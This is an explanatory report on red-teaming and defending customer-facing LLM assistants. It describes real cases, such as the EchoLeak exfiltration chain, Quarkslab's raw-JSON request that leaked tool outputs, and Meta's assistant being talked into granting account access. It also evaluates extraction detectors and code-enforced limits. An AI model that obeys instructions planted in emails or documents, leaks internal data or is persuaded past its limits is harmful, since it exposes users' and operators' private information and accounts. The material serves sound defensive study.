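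The same behaviour can be a flaw in one application and a requirement in another, as the security company Quarkslab found when it red-teamed a customer's support assistant.

### The support assistant that refused 129 times

*I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes how Quarkslab's team made more than 200 attempts against the assistant in the customer's pre-production environment. The first 129 tried to get information about the assistant itself, in about a dozen forms, and all failed. Some added the request to an ordinary support question, while others disguised it or imitated debugging records and tool results.

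With attempt 130, the team changed its approach. Instead of asking about the assistant, it asked for the reply in a particular format, as raw structured data rather than prose. That attempt failed too, but attempt 131 produced the first leak. Over the rest of the engagement, the team obtained:

- the names of the assistant's agents and the router, the component that decides which agent handles a request
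- the tools the agents called and the arguments they passed
- retrieved documents with their metadata, including internal procedures written for support staff
- the output of the safety classifier, which screens messages for risk

The system prompt never leaked. Once the format request worked, a small script could collect the knowledge base subject by subject.

El Yadini explains that the guardrail in the system prompt applied to the question but not the answer. A customer who asks the refund assistant about order 4471 might learn in prose that her kettle arrived on Tuesday. If she asks for the same answer as raw data, she might get the whole order record, including a staff note calling her a frequent complainer. Both requests are legitimate, so a rule against discussing the assistant's instructions wouldn't apply. The classifier's output can also help an attacker by showing which wordings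 get past the safety check.

A test of the model alone could not have found this leak, because the model has no agents, tool calls or staff procedures of its own to disclose. Such a test could have shown that the model writes structured data when asked, but developers want it to do that. The refund assistant needs structured data for every tool call, so a supplier that trained the model to refuse would break the product. El Yadini also doesn't blame LangChain, the open-source framework that connected the assistant's parts, and recommends filtering the output.

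To protect the customer, El Yadini demonstrates the attack on an assistant for a fictional health insurer, built with five agents and four tools. This lab is simpler than the real target, and it runs on GPT-4.1 mini because Quarkslab didn't know which model the customer used. El Yadini reports no success rates. The lab therefore shows how the leak can happen, but not how often it would happen in the customer's assistant or any other.

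*Exploiting LLM Write Primitives*, by the security company Praetorian, describes an assistant that could answer in chat only through fixed templates, which kept the system prompt from appearing there. But the model also filled in forms for users, and the testers extracted the prompt through the form fields. Testing the model alone might have shown that it would disclose its instructions, but not that the forms would expose them.

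### Persistence without a long conversation

Quarkslab's breakthrough shows the value of repeated attempts more than of long conversations. The team used PyRIT to run both series of prompts and multi-turn conversations, then replayed promising messages in fresh sessions until they worked reliably. The attack therefore didn't depend on pressure built up during earlier refusals. A single reply could contain a tool's raw output, so the team didn't have to combine fragments either. It needed to accumulate results only afterwards, when it collected documents one subject at a time.

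A team that had stopped after 129 failures could have used the 3/n rule to claim that its attacks succeeded less than 2.3% of the time. That estimate would have been fair for more requests of the same kinds, but it would not have applied to requests for a different format, because the 129 attempts varied the wording and disguise of one basic idea.

The shop could guard against this by dividing its attempts among different ideas. With 130 messages, it could try 13 kinds of request ten times each. It would test a wider variety of requests but miss some rare failures. It could then repeat whichever approaches looked promising.

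The success criterion matters as much as the number of attempts. A judge that compared replies only with the system prompt would have marked attempt 131 as another failure. Quarkslab's testers found the leak because they looked for any internal data that crossed the output boundary.

### Flaws outside the model

An application can have security flaws even if its model behaves well. By October 2024, Microsoft's AI red team had tested over 100 products in more than 80 operations. In one of Bullwinkel and colleagues' five case studies, the team tested a video-processing application that used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program. An attacker could upload a specially made video file that caused the application's server to send requests to internal systems outsiders couldn't reach. The attack crossed the file-upload boundary, and testing the model alone would not have revealed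 it. The application's developers updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network.

The researchers also mention an attack on the connection between an application and its users. Outsiders reconstructed encrypted replies from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot by measuring token lengths. A tester reading the replies would have found nothing wrong.

But the paper is weaker evidence against model testing than its emphasis on whole systems might suggest. The other four case studies concern an image model that obeyed harmful instructions written on pictures, a model that could help automate scams, a chatbot's replies to people in distress, and gender bias in generated images. The researchers attribute all four to inadequate safety training or bias in the model, so model tests could have found them. They recommend looking for flaws in both the model and the whole system.

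In *When RAG Chatbots Expose Their Backend*, Madrid-García and Rujas (2026) describe a more recent failure outside the model, in a public medical chatbot for patients. With help from Claude Opus 4.6, they tried eight ways of extracting its system prompt. The chatbot generally deflected direct requests. The researchers then opened Chrome's developer tools, which show the data a web page exchanges with its server, and found the system prompt in the data sent with every question.

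Without logging in, the researchers could also retrieve the text of all eight documents in the knowledge base and the 1,000 most recent conversations with patients. According to its published description, the chatbot didn't store chat histories. After the researchers reported the flaws in April 2026, the chatbot went offline for repairs.

The data crossed the boundary between the web page and the server, so neither a test of the model alone nor a test that examined only the finished chatbot's replies could have found the exposure. Madrid-García and Rujas caution against generalising from one deployment, but they declare no funding or conflicts of interest, so this case is a useful check on the reports from security companies.

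### EchoLeak

The best-documented case in which both the model and the application failed is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot can read an employee's emails and files to answer questions about them. An outside attacker could send the employee an email containing planted instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, the reply could send private data to the attacker without the employee clicking anything.

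Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, reported the flaw in Copilot for Aim Labs, a security company's research group. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, trace how an attack gets through Copilot's defences.

| Stage | What went wrong | Could a test of the model alone have found it? |
|---|---|---|
| The email enters Copilot | A classifier for planted instructions missed them because they looked like a normal request to the recipient | No, the classifier is a separate component |
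| The model writes a reply | It followed the email and put private data into a link address | Yes, if the test included planted text |
| The reply leaves the model | A filter that removed outside links missed a less common way of writing them | No |
| The page loads an image | The page blocked unknown addresses but allowed a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch from them | No |

Either a model that ignored the email or a filter that caught the link would have stopped the attack, and the filter would have required no change to the model. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that customers didn't have to do anything. A fix to a widely used application can therefore reach many organisations at once, which weakens one of the main arguments for concentrating on models.

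*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft scored EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers.

EchoLeak was also less novel than some accounts suggest. Willison had already seen similar leaks in a dozen products, although Reddy and Gujral describe earlier attacks of this kind as largely theoretical. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes one in Copilot itself, which researchers discovered in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. That attack also took data from a user's inbox, but the user had to click a link.

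Blocking one route for leaking data doesn't block the others. Amazon fixed a related weakness in the Amazon Q for Business assistant by no longer displaying links. That fix would not have stopped ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when it was connected to a user's Gmail. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains that the research agent itself visited the attacker's address from OpenAI's servers. A tester who monitored only the user's browser could have missed the leak.

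ChatGPT's optional Lockdown Mode restricts connections to outside services. But TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that the security company Check Point bypassed it through the web page preview, where pop-up windows escaped the restrictions. The weakness was in the code that displayed the preview, so a model-only test could not have found it. OpenAI has since fixed the weakness.

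### Who can make the repair

The line between model and application is less clear than the dispute implies, because suppliers often sell a model together with other software. OpenAI's API, for example, includes a feature that compresses long conversations into an encrypted form that users cannot read. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* describes how the security company Xint used this feature to recover hidden reasoning from GPT-5.6 Sol. Xint put the reasoning into the compressed conversation and then asked an older model to repeat its input.

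The older model followed its instructions. The feature that carried the text between the two models caused the leak, so testing either model alone would have missed it. The shop's red team wouldn't have been the right group to look for it, because only OpenAI could change the feature. OpenAI deployed a fix on October 23, 2026.

Whether to focus on testing the model or the whole application therefore depends partly on who will use the results. The shop can't retrain the model it buys, but it can change what its refund tool accepts and what its page displays. It should use other people's model tests to choose a supplier and spend most of its own effort on testing the application. A supplier with thousands of customers has more reason to test the model because it can't inspect every product they build, but it should also test its own interface as an application.

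### What selected cases can establish

The well-documented medical chatbot case is enough to show that model tests can miss a serious flaw. But published cases can't show how often that happens, because people publish the tests that found something. A company that tried and failed to break a customer's assistant would have little to write about, and the customer might not let it publish anyway.

Quarkslab's *From Prompt to Pwned* describes another engagement, in which testers took over an administrator's account on a customer's live application. The page ran code contained in the model's reply, and the server let any logged-in user open another user's conversation, so an administrator who opened the attacker's conversation could lose control of the account. A model-only test could have shown that the model would repeat the code, but not that the page would run it. Security companies have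 a commercial reason to choose alarming examples, and the article ends by inviting readers to ask about Quarkslab's security audits. That doesn't make the report false, but neither of Quarkslab's articles shows how many assistants withstood the same methods.

Microsoft's paper has a similar gap, since it covers more than 80 operations but gives no failure rates. The researchers could have written the same five case studies whether they found serious application flaws in five operations or in 75. Their work also ended in 2024, before many of today's agents existed, so even a complete count might not describe current products.

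The cases also provide little evidence about what attackers do in practice. Researchers found EchoLeak and ShadowLeak, and neither is known to have been used in a campaign against real victims. One exception is Meta's AI support assistant. Petersen reports that Meta admitted in June 2026 that attackers had used simple social engineering, not malicious code, to trick the assistant into giving them access to Instagram accounts. A model test might have revealed that the assistant was easy to persuade, but the attackers could take accounts only because Meta had given it the power to grant access.

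In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) argue that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". Their criticism also applies to whole-application tests, because a team can test the complete refund assistant but look only at its replies and miss everything that Madrid-García and Rujas found in the browser.

None of these cases compares the two approaches on the same product with the same budget. To make that comparison, a company could give one team the model and its system prompt, give another the complete application, and allow both the same number of hours. It would then count the distinct flaws each team found that led to a real loss in the complete application. A result from one product would be weak evidence about others, so the company would need to repeat the comparison across many applications and publish the results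 even when the team testing the complete application found nothing extra.

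## The case for detecting attacks as they happen

However carefully the shop tests its refund assistant, some weaknesses will remain when customers start using it. The red team may have missed a kind of attack entirely or tried it too few times. A detection layer estimates whether a message, reply or session is an attack, so the shop can respond while the attack is under way. It will sometimes miss attacks or stop honest customers, and its value depends on how often it does each.

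### What supporters of detection argue

Supporters first argue that some rules can't be written as code. A program can easily check whether a refund is above $200, but it can't as easily check whether the assistant is helping a customer word a false claim, or explaining the staff guidance on fraud in enough detail to help a fraudster. Those judgements depend on what the text means, which software can only estimate.

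The assistant also needs some of its sensitive material to do its job. *PromptKeeper* (Jiang, Jin and He, 2024) argues that the only way to keep a system prompt perfectly private is not to give it to the model, which would also remove the prompt's influence on the replies. If the shop wants the model to apply staff-only guidance on suspicious claims, it has to put that guidance in the model's input and accept some risk of exposure.

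Finally, the shop can stop and study an attack that it notices. Quarkslab's team failed 130 times before its first leak, and anyone monitoring the attempts could have intervened after any of those failures. Stopping an attack early also limits the loss. The customer who collected ten of the shop's rules in six turns had only six rules after turn three.

OWASP's *Input threats*, another part of its AI Exchange, lists possible responses to an alarm. The shop could slow down or suspend the account, disable risky tools, preserve the logs for investigators, and add the attack to its regular tests. *Stateful Cooperative Agents Safeguarding LLMs Against Evolving Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) combines detection with misdirection, forensic analysis and policy updates, and measures how much of the attacker's resources the defence uses up. *HoneyRoute* (2026) sends suspected attackers to a decoy model.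 A decoy refund assistant could contain a worthless discount code, and anyone who entered it at the checkout would reveal themselves as an attacker.

### What different detectors can read

| The detector reads | It can catch | It can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One message | A direct request for hidden instructions | Ordinary questions whose answers add up; attacks that arrive through documents or tools |
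| One reply | Hidden text that appears on the screen | Paraphrases, translations, and rules spread over several replies |
| The model's probabilities for the words in a reply | Signs that the hidden prompt shaped the reply, whatever its wording | Small disclosures that add up over several replies |
| The session | Repeated or escalating requests | Short attacks, and attacks spread over several sessions |

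The simplest reply filter blocks text that shares a run of words with the system prompt. Jiang and colleagues note that an attacker can get around it by having the model rephrase what it discloses. Nayan and colleagues tested a similar filter, which removes leaked text from replies, against two automated attacks on four models. The attacks recovered an exact copy of the prompt in at most 19% of cases, but the average overlap between the prompt and the recovered text, measured by ROUGE-L on a scale from 0 to 1, was between 0.34 and 0.66.

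PromptKeeper uses the model's probability for each token instead of comparing words. A reply that copies the system prompt is usually very predictable to a model that has the prompt in its input. PromptKeeper averages the log probabilities over the whole reply and compares the result with two reference distributions, one from replies the model wrote with the system prompt and one from replies it wrote to unrelated questions without the prompt. The developer chooses how strongly a reply must resemble the second group to pass.

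If a reply fails, PromptKeeper discards it and generates another from a dummy prompt, which has the same length and form as the real one but contains only general instructions. A plain refusal would be simpler, but refusals can also leak information. Suppose an attacker asks the refund assistant to repeat sentences that each contain a different guess at the ceiling. If the detector blocks only the guesses near $200, the blocked replies reveal the ceiling. Jiang and colleagues reproduced this problem with an email assistant that had a hidden 100-word limit. With regeneration, the assistant repeated the correct guess like the wrong ones, so its replies did not show the attacker which guess was correct.

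They compared several defences on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The scores below measure how similar in meaning the attacker's result was to the real prompt. Even a model with no system prompt scores well above zero, so that row is the baseline for judging a defence.

| Defence | Attack with hostile queries | Attack with ordinary queries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0 | 90.9 |
| Filter that rewrites suspicious queries | 89.3 | 90.9 |
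| Instruction not to reveal the prompt | 90.0 | 89.0 |
| Regeneration when a reply's embedding resembles the prompt's | 78.7 | 89.1 |
| PromptKeeper | 73.1 | 85.0 |
| No system prompt to steal | 73.2 | 83.0 |

The ordinary-query attack reconstructs the prompt from answers to questions any customer might ask. The query filter had no effect on it because the queries contained nothing to filter. PromptKeeper removed most of the attacker's advantage, and the remaining gap between it and the last row is smaller than the errors Jiang and colleagues report.

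The refund assistant would be harder to protect this way. PromptKeeper needs the probability of every token, which many commercial APIs don't provide. It also works best when the hidden prompt stays the same, but the refund assistant's search adds different policy passages each turn. The larger difficulty is that customers use the assistant to learn some of its rules. A correct answer about returning opened pans should show the prompt's influence, and a reply regenerated without the shop's rules could state a policy that doesn't exist.

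### Why reading one message at a time misses accumulation

A per-message detector gives a message the same score regardless of what the customer asked earlier. If it allows a question about gift receipts from someone who has asked nothing else, it must also allow the same question from someone who already has nine of the twelve rules. A threshold strict enough to block the second person would also block the first.

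Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, define the problem formally. Let g be a risk score that depends on one turn, and G a score that can also use the earlier turns. Risk has accumulated over a session if the session as a whole breaks a policy and

max g < τ, but max G ≥ θ,

where τ and θ are the thresholds for a single turn and for the session. Suppose the shop's six ordinary questions each score 0.1 and the threshold for a turn is 0.5. No change in the customer's order of questions will make the per-message detector respond. A session score could rise with each newly disclosed rule and cross its own threshold at turn three.

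*The Salami Slicing Threat* (2026) shows how large this gap can be. In its test, GPT-4 screened each message before it reached GPT-4o. The filter cut the success rate of PAIR, an attack that keeps rewriting a single prompt, from 30% to 1%. Against a five-turn attack that escalates in small steps, the rate fell only from 87% to 84%. These attacks requested harmful content rather than hiding instructions, but the filter had the same limitation.

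Many multi-turn attackers aren't subtle. *HoneyRoute* tested its per-message detector on four escalating conversations written by people, and the detector flagged the opening message in all four. Four conversations are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that a multi-turn attack can have a suspicious first message.

### How AdvGuard follows a session

AdvGuard, Nayan and colleagues' detector, is designed for attackers who make many related attempts to extract a system prompt. It reads only the user's messages, not the replies or the prompt it is protecting. It works in five steps:

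1. A classifier gives each message a risk score from 0 to 1, using only that message. AdvGuard blocks the message if the score is above 0.8.
2. If the message passes, AdvGuard finds the most similar earlier message in the session, by comparing their embeddings. It links the two if their similarity exceeds a threshold, and records the similarity as the link's weight.
3. Linked messages form a cluster, which the researchers call a component. AdvGuard adds up the weights of the links in each component to get its score.
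4. Once a component holds at least 30 messages, an outlier test checks whether its score is unusually high compared with those of the other components.
5. A graph neural network, a model that learns from how items are connected, classifies each outlier as extraction or ordinary activity. If it finds extraction, AdvGuard refuses all further messages in the session.

The researchers set the similarity threshold in step 2 using 10,000 varied, harmless queries. They measured each query's similarity to its second-closest neighbour and chose the threshold so that 80% of those values fell below it. Most unrelated questions should therefore remain unlinked.

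The component score is

s = Σ w,

where each w is the weight of one link. Four messages joined by links of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 have a score of 2.4. Because each new message links to at most one earlier message, a component of 30 messages has 29 links. If their average weight is 0.8, the score is 23.2.

A high score doesn't prove bad intent. A customer who asks an assistant to revise a complaint letter 29 times could produce the same score as an attacker who rephrases one request 29 times. A fixed cutoff would stop many such customers. When the researchers flagged every component with a score of at least 0.5, they flagged 49.6% of harmless queries on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The outlier test, which uses Grubbs' test to measure how many standard deviations the highest score is above the mean, reduced that to 6.7%.

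The network in step 5 uses the component's shape as well as its size. Five messages joined by four links of equal weight might form a chain, with each message resembling the one before it, or a star, with four messages resembling the first. The total weight is the same in both cases. To make the difference explicit, AdvGuard turns each link into a point and connects two points when their original links share a message. The chain remains a chain, while the star's four points all become connected to one another. The network then combines each link's weight with those of its neighbours in three rounds.

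Neither shape is malicious in itself, so the network has to learn from labelled examples which arrangements tend to come from extraction attempts. On WildChat, adding the network reduced false positives from 6.7% to 3.18% without missing any more attacks. On OASST1, another set of conversations, the outlier test had already eliminated false positives, so adding the network didn't improve the results.

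### What AdvGuard achieved

Nayan and colleagues mixed queries from four attack collections with five sets of harmless queries. Across these mixes, AdvGuard caught 91.14% to 100% of hostile queries and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of harmless ones. On attacks from LeakAgent, a program trained to extract private information, AdvGuard caught at least 94%, compared with about 35% for PromptGuard 2 and 72% for LLM Guard. The comparison favours AdvGuard somewhat, because the researchers trained it on prompt extraction but used the other two, which are general-purpose detectors, as released.

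In a separate test, the researchers left one attack family out of the training data and then tested the detector on it. Average recall was 99.98%, with no false positives. This is good evidence that the network didn't merely memorise the wording of particular attack programs, but weaker evidence that it would catch a patient human attacker, since all four families came from published attack research.

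Both attack programs in the leakage tests revised their queries in response to earlier results, including refusals. Across the four models, AdvGuard did worst when LeakAgent attacked Qwen 2.5:

| Defence | Exact copies | Copies within a longer text | Word overlap (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Protective instructions before and after the query | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
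| Filter that removes leaked text | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Prompt rewritten to be harder to extract | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| AdvGuard | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| PromptKeeper | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.34 |

AdvGuard prevented nearly all the exact copies, but the word overlap shows that considerable text resembling the prompt still leaked. It did better in the other seven combinations of model and attack, where the overlap was at most 0.30. PromptKeeper outperformed it on Qwen 2.5, but PromptKeeper needs access to the reply, the secret prompt and the model's probabilities. AdvGuard needs none of these, so a developer who buys access to a model through an ordinary API could use it. It added an average of 33 milliseconds per query.

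All four models in that experiment were open and fairly small. The oldest was GPT-2, from 2019, and Qwen 2.5 dates from September 2024. AdvGuard's ability to recognise hostile messages needn't depend on the model it protects, but the amount of leakage does, so these results don't predict how much of its prompt a current commercial model would disclose with AdvGuard in place.

### Attacks that AdvGuard can miss

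The session stage can't act until one component contains 30 messages, and after that it checks only every ten messages. Harmless conversations in the researchers' tests averaged 4.3, 8.6 and 12.5 turns, depending on the dataset. Even the most resistant target in *Just Ask* disclosed its instructions after 11 turns, so an attacker like that would finish long before the session stage could act.

Catching short attacks therefore depends on the classifier that reads one message at a time. In a test designed for early detection, it caught at least 95% of hostile queries from each of five collections, but it caught only 69% in another experiment that removed the later stages. The two experiments used different hostile queries, and the explicit ones were probably easier to catch.

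The difference in recall matters when an attacker can try again. If an attacker makes ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets past the classifier is 40% at 95% recall and 98% at 69% recall. The attacker's chance of success is lower, because a message that gets through still has to work on the model.

The long test streams suit AdvGuard's session stage better than most real conversations would. The researchers shuffled attacks into streams of thousands of queries, which gave related attempts time to build large components. These streams reasonably imitate an automated attack that runs all afternoon, but not a customer who asks the refund assistant ten questions and leaves. AdvGuard also clears its graph periodically, for example every 24 hours, so someone who made 29 related attempts a day would never reach the minimum.

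A longer session wouldn't necessarily help AdvGuard detect accumulation, either. AdvGuard is good at finding repetition because it links messages that resemble one another. The customer who reconstructed ten rules asked about late parcels, a cracked bowl, opened pans and a gift receipt, and even 30 such questions might never form one component. AdvGuard also doesn't process the replies, so it couldn't detect that each answer added another rule.

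Nayan and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can paraphrase heavily or split their queries among several identities, but argue that this requires more queries and makes the results harder to combine. That seems right for an automated search that depends on refining one request. The argument is weaker when an attack needs only six ordinary questions.

The researchers exclude attacks delivered only through documents or tools, as well as those spread across accounts or independently identified sessions. *Magnet* (2026) addresses attacks across sessions by looking for capabilities that a user accumulates over time. It compares these attacks to slow network attacks, in which an intruder keeps activity too low to trigger an alarm. The shop could link a customer's sessions through an account, which would somewhat reduce the customer's privacy, but it couldn't reliably link those of anonymous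 visitors.

### Auditing the whole conversation

*The Salami Slicing Threat* proposes a more direct way to detect accumulation, called cumulative query auditing. Before the application answers a new message, it joins that message to all the user's earlier ones and asks a model whether the combined text is harmful. If it is, the application refuses to continue. This check can work from the second message onwards, even if the messages don't resemble one another.

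With GPT-4o as both the target and the auditor, the audit had these effects on four multi-turn attacks:

| Attack | Success without auditing | Success with auditing |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation in small steps | 87% | 48% |
| Adaptive version of that attack | 91% | 65% |
| Crescendo | 64% | 38% |
| Contextual Interaction Attack | 54% | 19% |

The reported reduction is about 40% across all the attacks, but the adaptive attack's success fell by only 29%, and it still worked almost two times in three. That result matters most to a defender because a real attacker can also respond to refusals.

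The paper proves that auditing will make the model refuse before a conversation reaches the forbidden level of harm, assuming that the harm added at each turn sums to the harm a model would recognise in the combined messages. The researchers say that this assumption may not hold in practice, and the attacks that got through suggest that it often doesn't, since individually mild messages can remain mild when read together.

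That problem is especially serious for the refund assistant. An auditor that joined the customer's six questions would find a list of questions about returns, because the disclosed rules accumulate in the replies. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a defence for Anthropic's Claude models that comes closer to what the shop needs. Its exchange classifier assesses each part of a reply in the context of the conversation, so it can recognise text that would look harmless alone. The shop could go further by applying the red team's running list of disclosed rules to live sessions and raising an alarm at six of the twelve, though an honest customer with several problems might also trigger it.

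None of 52 harmless prompts caused a refusal in the test of cumulative auditing, but by the 3/n rule, the true refusal rate could still be as high as about 6%. Auditing also takes more compute as a conversation grows, because the auditor rereads the earlier messages at each turn. Over ten turns, it reads 55 messages.

Researchers disagree about which pattern in a session is most useful. *HoneyRoute* found that rules based on accumulated risk wrongly flagged 73–97% of harmless sessions, while rules based on a rising trend in risk flagged 0–7% and still caught every attack in that test. The harmless sessions had fairly high risk scores throughout, so adding up the scores made ordinary users look dangerous. But the trend rule often responded late, raising the alarm before the final harmful request in only six of 14 attacks in one test.

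*Peak + Accumulation* (2026) instead treats persistence as the main signal. It relies on earlier work which found that multi-turn jailbreaks behave much like repeated single-turn attempts, with success rising towards a limit as the attacker keeps trying. On that view, a detector should look for repeated attempts, even if they don't become more extreme. The two approaches suit different attackers, but neither would easily catch the shop's customer, whose questions don't escalate or repeat.

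The datasets can also make session detectors look better than they are. Mishra and colleagues found that in CoSafe, a collection of multi-turn attacks, every gradual attack had three user turns and every comparison session had one, so a program that only counted turns could separate the two perfectly. To prevent this, they built a benchmark in which attacks and harmless conversations all had eight turns.

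Computer-generated conversations can be an unrealistic test of a detector. Llama Guard 3 had an AUROC of about 1.0 on them, but 0.695 on attacks written by people. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless session, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The researchers' own session detector scored 0.919, and Qwen3Guard, a general safety classifier that read the full conversation, scored 0.997. A purpose-built session detector isn't necessarily better than a good general classifier that can read the whole transcript.

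OWASP includes a broader version of session detection, called "unwanted input series handling", in its AI Exchange. It recommends looking for dense groups of similar inputs within a period of time, not only in consecutive messages, because an attacker can alternate probes with unrelated requests. It also suggests looking for unusually heavy use. Both methods require the application to know which inputs came from the same person. OWASP warns that researchers and other legitimate users can resemble attackers, and says this control doesn't prevent attacks on its own.

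### How many alarms are real

A low false-positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms, because honest users send far more messages than attackers do. Suppose the refund assistant receives 100,000 queries, of which 100 are hostile. A detector with 95% recall catches 95 of them. If it also flags 3.4% of the 99,900 harmless queries, it raises about 3,397 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

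95 ÷ (95 + 3,397) ≈ 2.7%.

The result depends heavily on how common attacks are and on how rarely the detector flags honest users. The table keeps recall at 95%.

| Hostile queries | False-positive rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 in 100,000 | 3.4% | 9,500 | 3,060 | 76% |
| 100 in 100,000 | 3.4% | 95 | 3,397 | 2.7% |
| 100 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

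The first row uses the ratio Nayan and colleagues chose for their mixed streams, one hostile query in ten. Having that many attacks helps measure recall, but it would make the alarms look far more trustworthy than they would be in most deployments.

Their F1 scores, which combine recall with the share of alarms that are real, should be treated with caution. In one test, they report an F1 of 98.11%, with recall of 99.95% and a false-positive rate of 3.40%. At the stated ratio of one hostile query in ten, those rates would give an F1 of about 87%. The results do fit that ratio in their test of several attack families mixed into WildChat conversations, where F1 was 85.74% and about a quarter of the alarms were false.

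False-positive rates well below 3.4% are possible for some tasks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* set thresholds so that its classifiers refused 0.1% of WildChat traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes the previous generation, tested 5,000 real conversations with Claude and found that the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. These systems look for dangerous requests that ordinary users seldom make. Detecting prompt extraction in the refund assistant is harder because honest customers routinely ask about the rules.

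Reviewing all 3,397 false alarms separately, at five minutes each, would take 283 hours. The shop could reduce this work by grouping alarms by session. If the 100 hostile queries came from five sessions, staff would have only five attacks to find, and several alarms in one session would be stronger evidence of an attack than one. But false alarms can cluster too, because a customer who keeps asking about the same late parcel may trigger the detector repeatedly.

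How many false alarms the shop can tolerate depends on what happens after each one. OWASP recommends matching the response to the detector's confidence and the possible harm. With a 2.7% chance that an alarm is real, the shop could reasonably ask an employee to approve the customer's next refund. An honest customer with a cracked kettle would wait a little longer. AdvGuard's session stage instead refuses every later message, so she would be unable to finish her claim.

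## The case for keeping secrets out of the model and enforcing rules in code

The shop can protect its discount code without deciding which customers are attackers. If it removes the code from the system prompt, nobody can extract it from there, and no honest customer has to wait because a detector mistook her for an attacker. If the refund service blocks refunds over $200 unless an employee approves them, a customer can't get a larger one just by convincing the model that the limit doesn't apply.

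Developers who take this approach assume that a model may repeat anything it has read, and that someone may talk it into doing anything it can do. They can't reliably prevent either, so they limit what the model reads and what the surrounding code lets it do.

An instruction to keep the code secret only lowers the chance of disclosure on each attempt, so a persistent attacker may still succeed. If the code never enters the model's input, the model can't disclose it however often the attacker asks. The shop also doesn't have to predict the attack, because a spending limit works the same way against a forged approval, a planted policy page or a trick nobody has thought of yet. It works even when there is no attacker and the model has misread an order.

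### OWASP's 2026 advice and ranking

OWASP's 2026 list takes this position. Invicti quotes OWASP's advice to design "under the assumption that hidden context is discoverable" and to treat nothing in that context as secret. According to SC Media, OWASP tells developers to keep credentials, tokens and other secrets out of hidden context, and never to make it the only control over who may do what. The refund assistant's prompt can still mention that large refunds go to staff, which helps the assistant give accurate answers. The first version was flawed because the shop lost money whenever the model ignored that sentence.

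OWASP ranked its earlier lists by practitioners' votes alone. For 2026, it gave the votes 75% of the weight and incident records 25%. ReversingLabs, a software security company, reports that the project gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. The project's automatic classifiers found enough detail to sort 6,639 of them. The project leads kept the incidents' weight low so that one year of noisy data couldn't outweigh practitioners' votes.

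| Risk | What it covers | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Input that changes the model's behaviour in unintended ways | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Private data that gets out | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | More functions, permissions or autonomy than the task needs | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | Compromised models, data or software from others | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | Tampering with what a model learns from | 4 | 5 |
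| Unbounded consumption | Requests that run up costs or exhaust the service | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | Wrong output that people or software act on | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure | Disclosure of material meant only for the model | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in document search and memory | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | Software that trusts the model's output too much | 5 | 10 |

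Prompt injection kept first place in OWASP's top ten because of the vote. Infosecurity Magazine reports that it wouldn't have made the list on incidents alone. OWASP attributes the low incident count to a "defense effect," in which teams work so hard to stop injections that few successful ones reach a public database.

That explanation is plausible, but a low count can't confirm it. The count would also be low if attackers seldom tried, if victims didn't notice, or if the classifiers sorted incidents by result rather than by attack method. For example, an injection that exposed a customer's address could easily be counted as sensitive information disclosure. To test its explanation, OWASP would need records of the attempts that defences blocked.

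Two other findings in the incident data support limits on the model's powers more directly. Excessive agency rose three places, and both the vote and the incidents supported the rise. Misinformation ranked near the top of the incident record, although voters had put it near the bottom, and it often involves no attacker. A refund service that checks the payment record would catch a mistake about the price of a kettle, which a detector that looks for hostile messages would miss.

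In announcing the list, OWASP (2026) quoted its founder, Steve Wilson, who recommends "assuming AI will sometimes fail or be fooled" and putting enforceable controls around what the AI can reach and do. The announcement also introduced the Agent Control Standard, a donated specification meant to help developers enforce such controls while an agent runs.

### Giving the model less to disclose

Data minimisation means giving the model, and keeping in logs, only the data that a task needs. The term comes from privacy law, where Article 5(1)(c) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose of the processing. An organisation therefore has to name a specific purpose before it can judge how much data is enough, and the possibility that data might improve the model's output isn't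 specific enough.

The article covers personal data, such as a customer's phone number, but not the discount code. The shop can still ask whether the task requires each item in the model's input. Five habits follow from that question.

A lookup tool should return only the fields the task needs. An order record might have 40 fields, but a claim for a cracked kettle needs only four: the item, the price, the delivery date and any earlier refund. If the tool returns all 40, the other 36 are available to an attacker even if the prompt tells the model to ignore them.

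**The policy library should search only the passages that the logged-in person may read.** Suppose it instead takes the five closest passages from the whole library and then removes three that are for staff. That leaves two passages for a customer's question, although the library may contain other public ones that would have answered it. A mistake in the removal step would also put staff guidance into the model's input.

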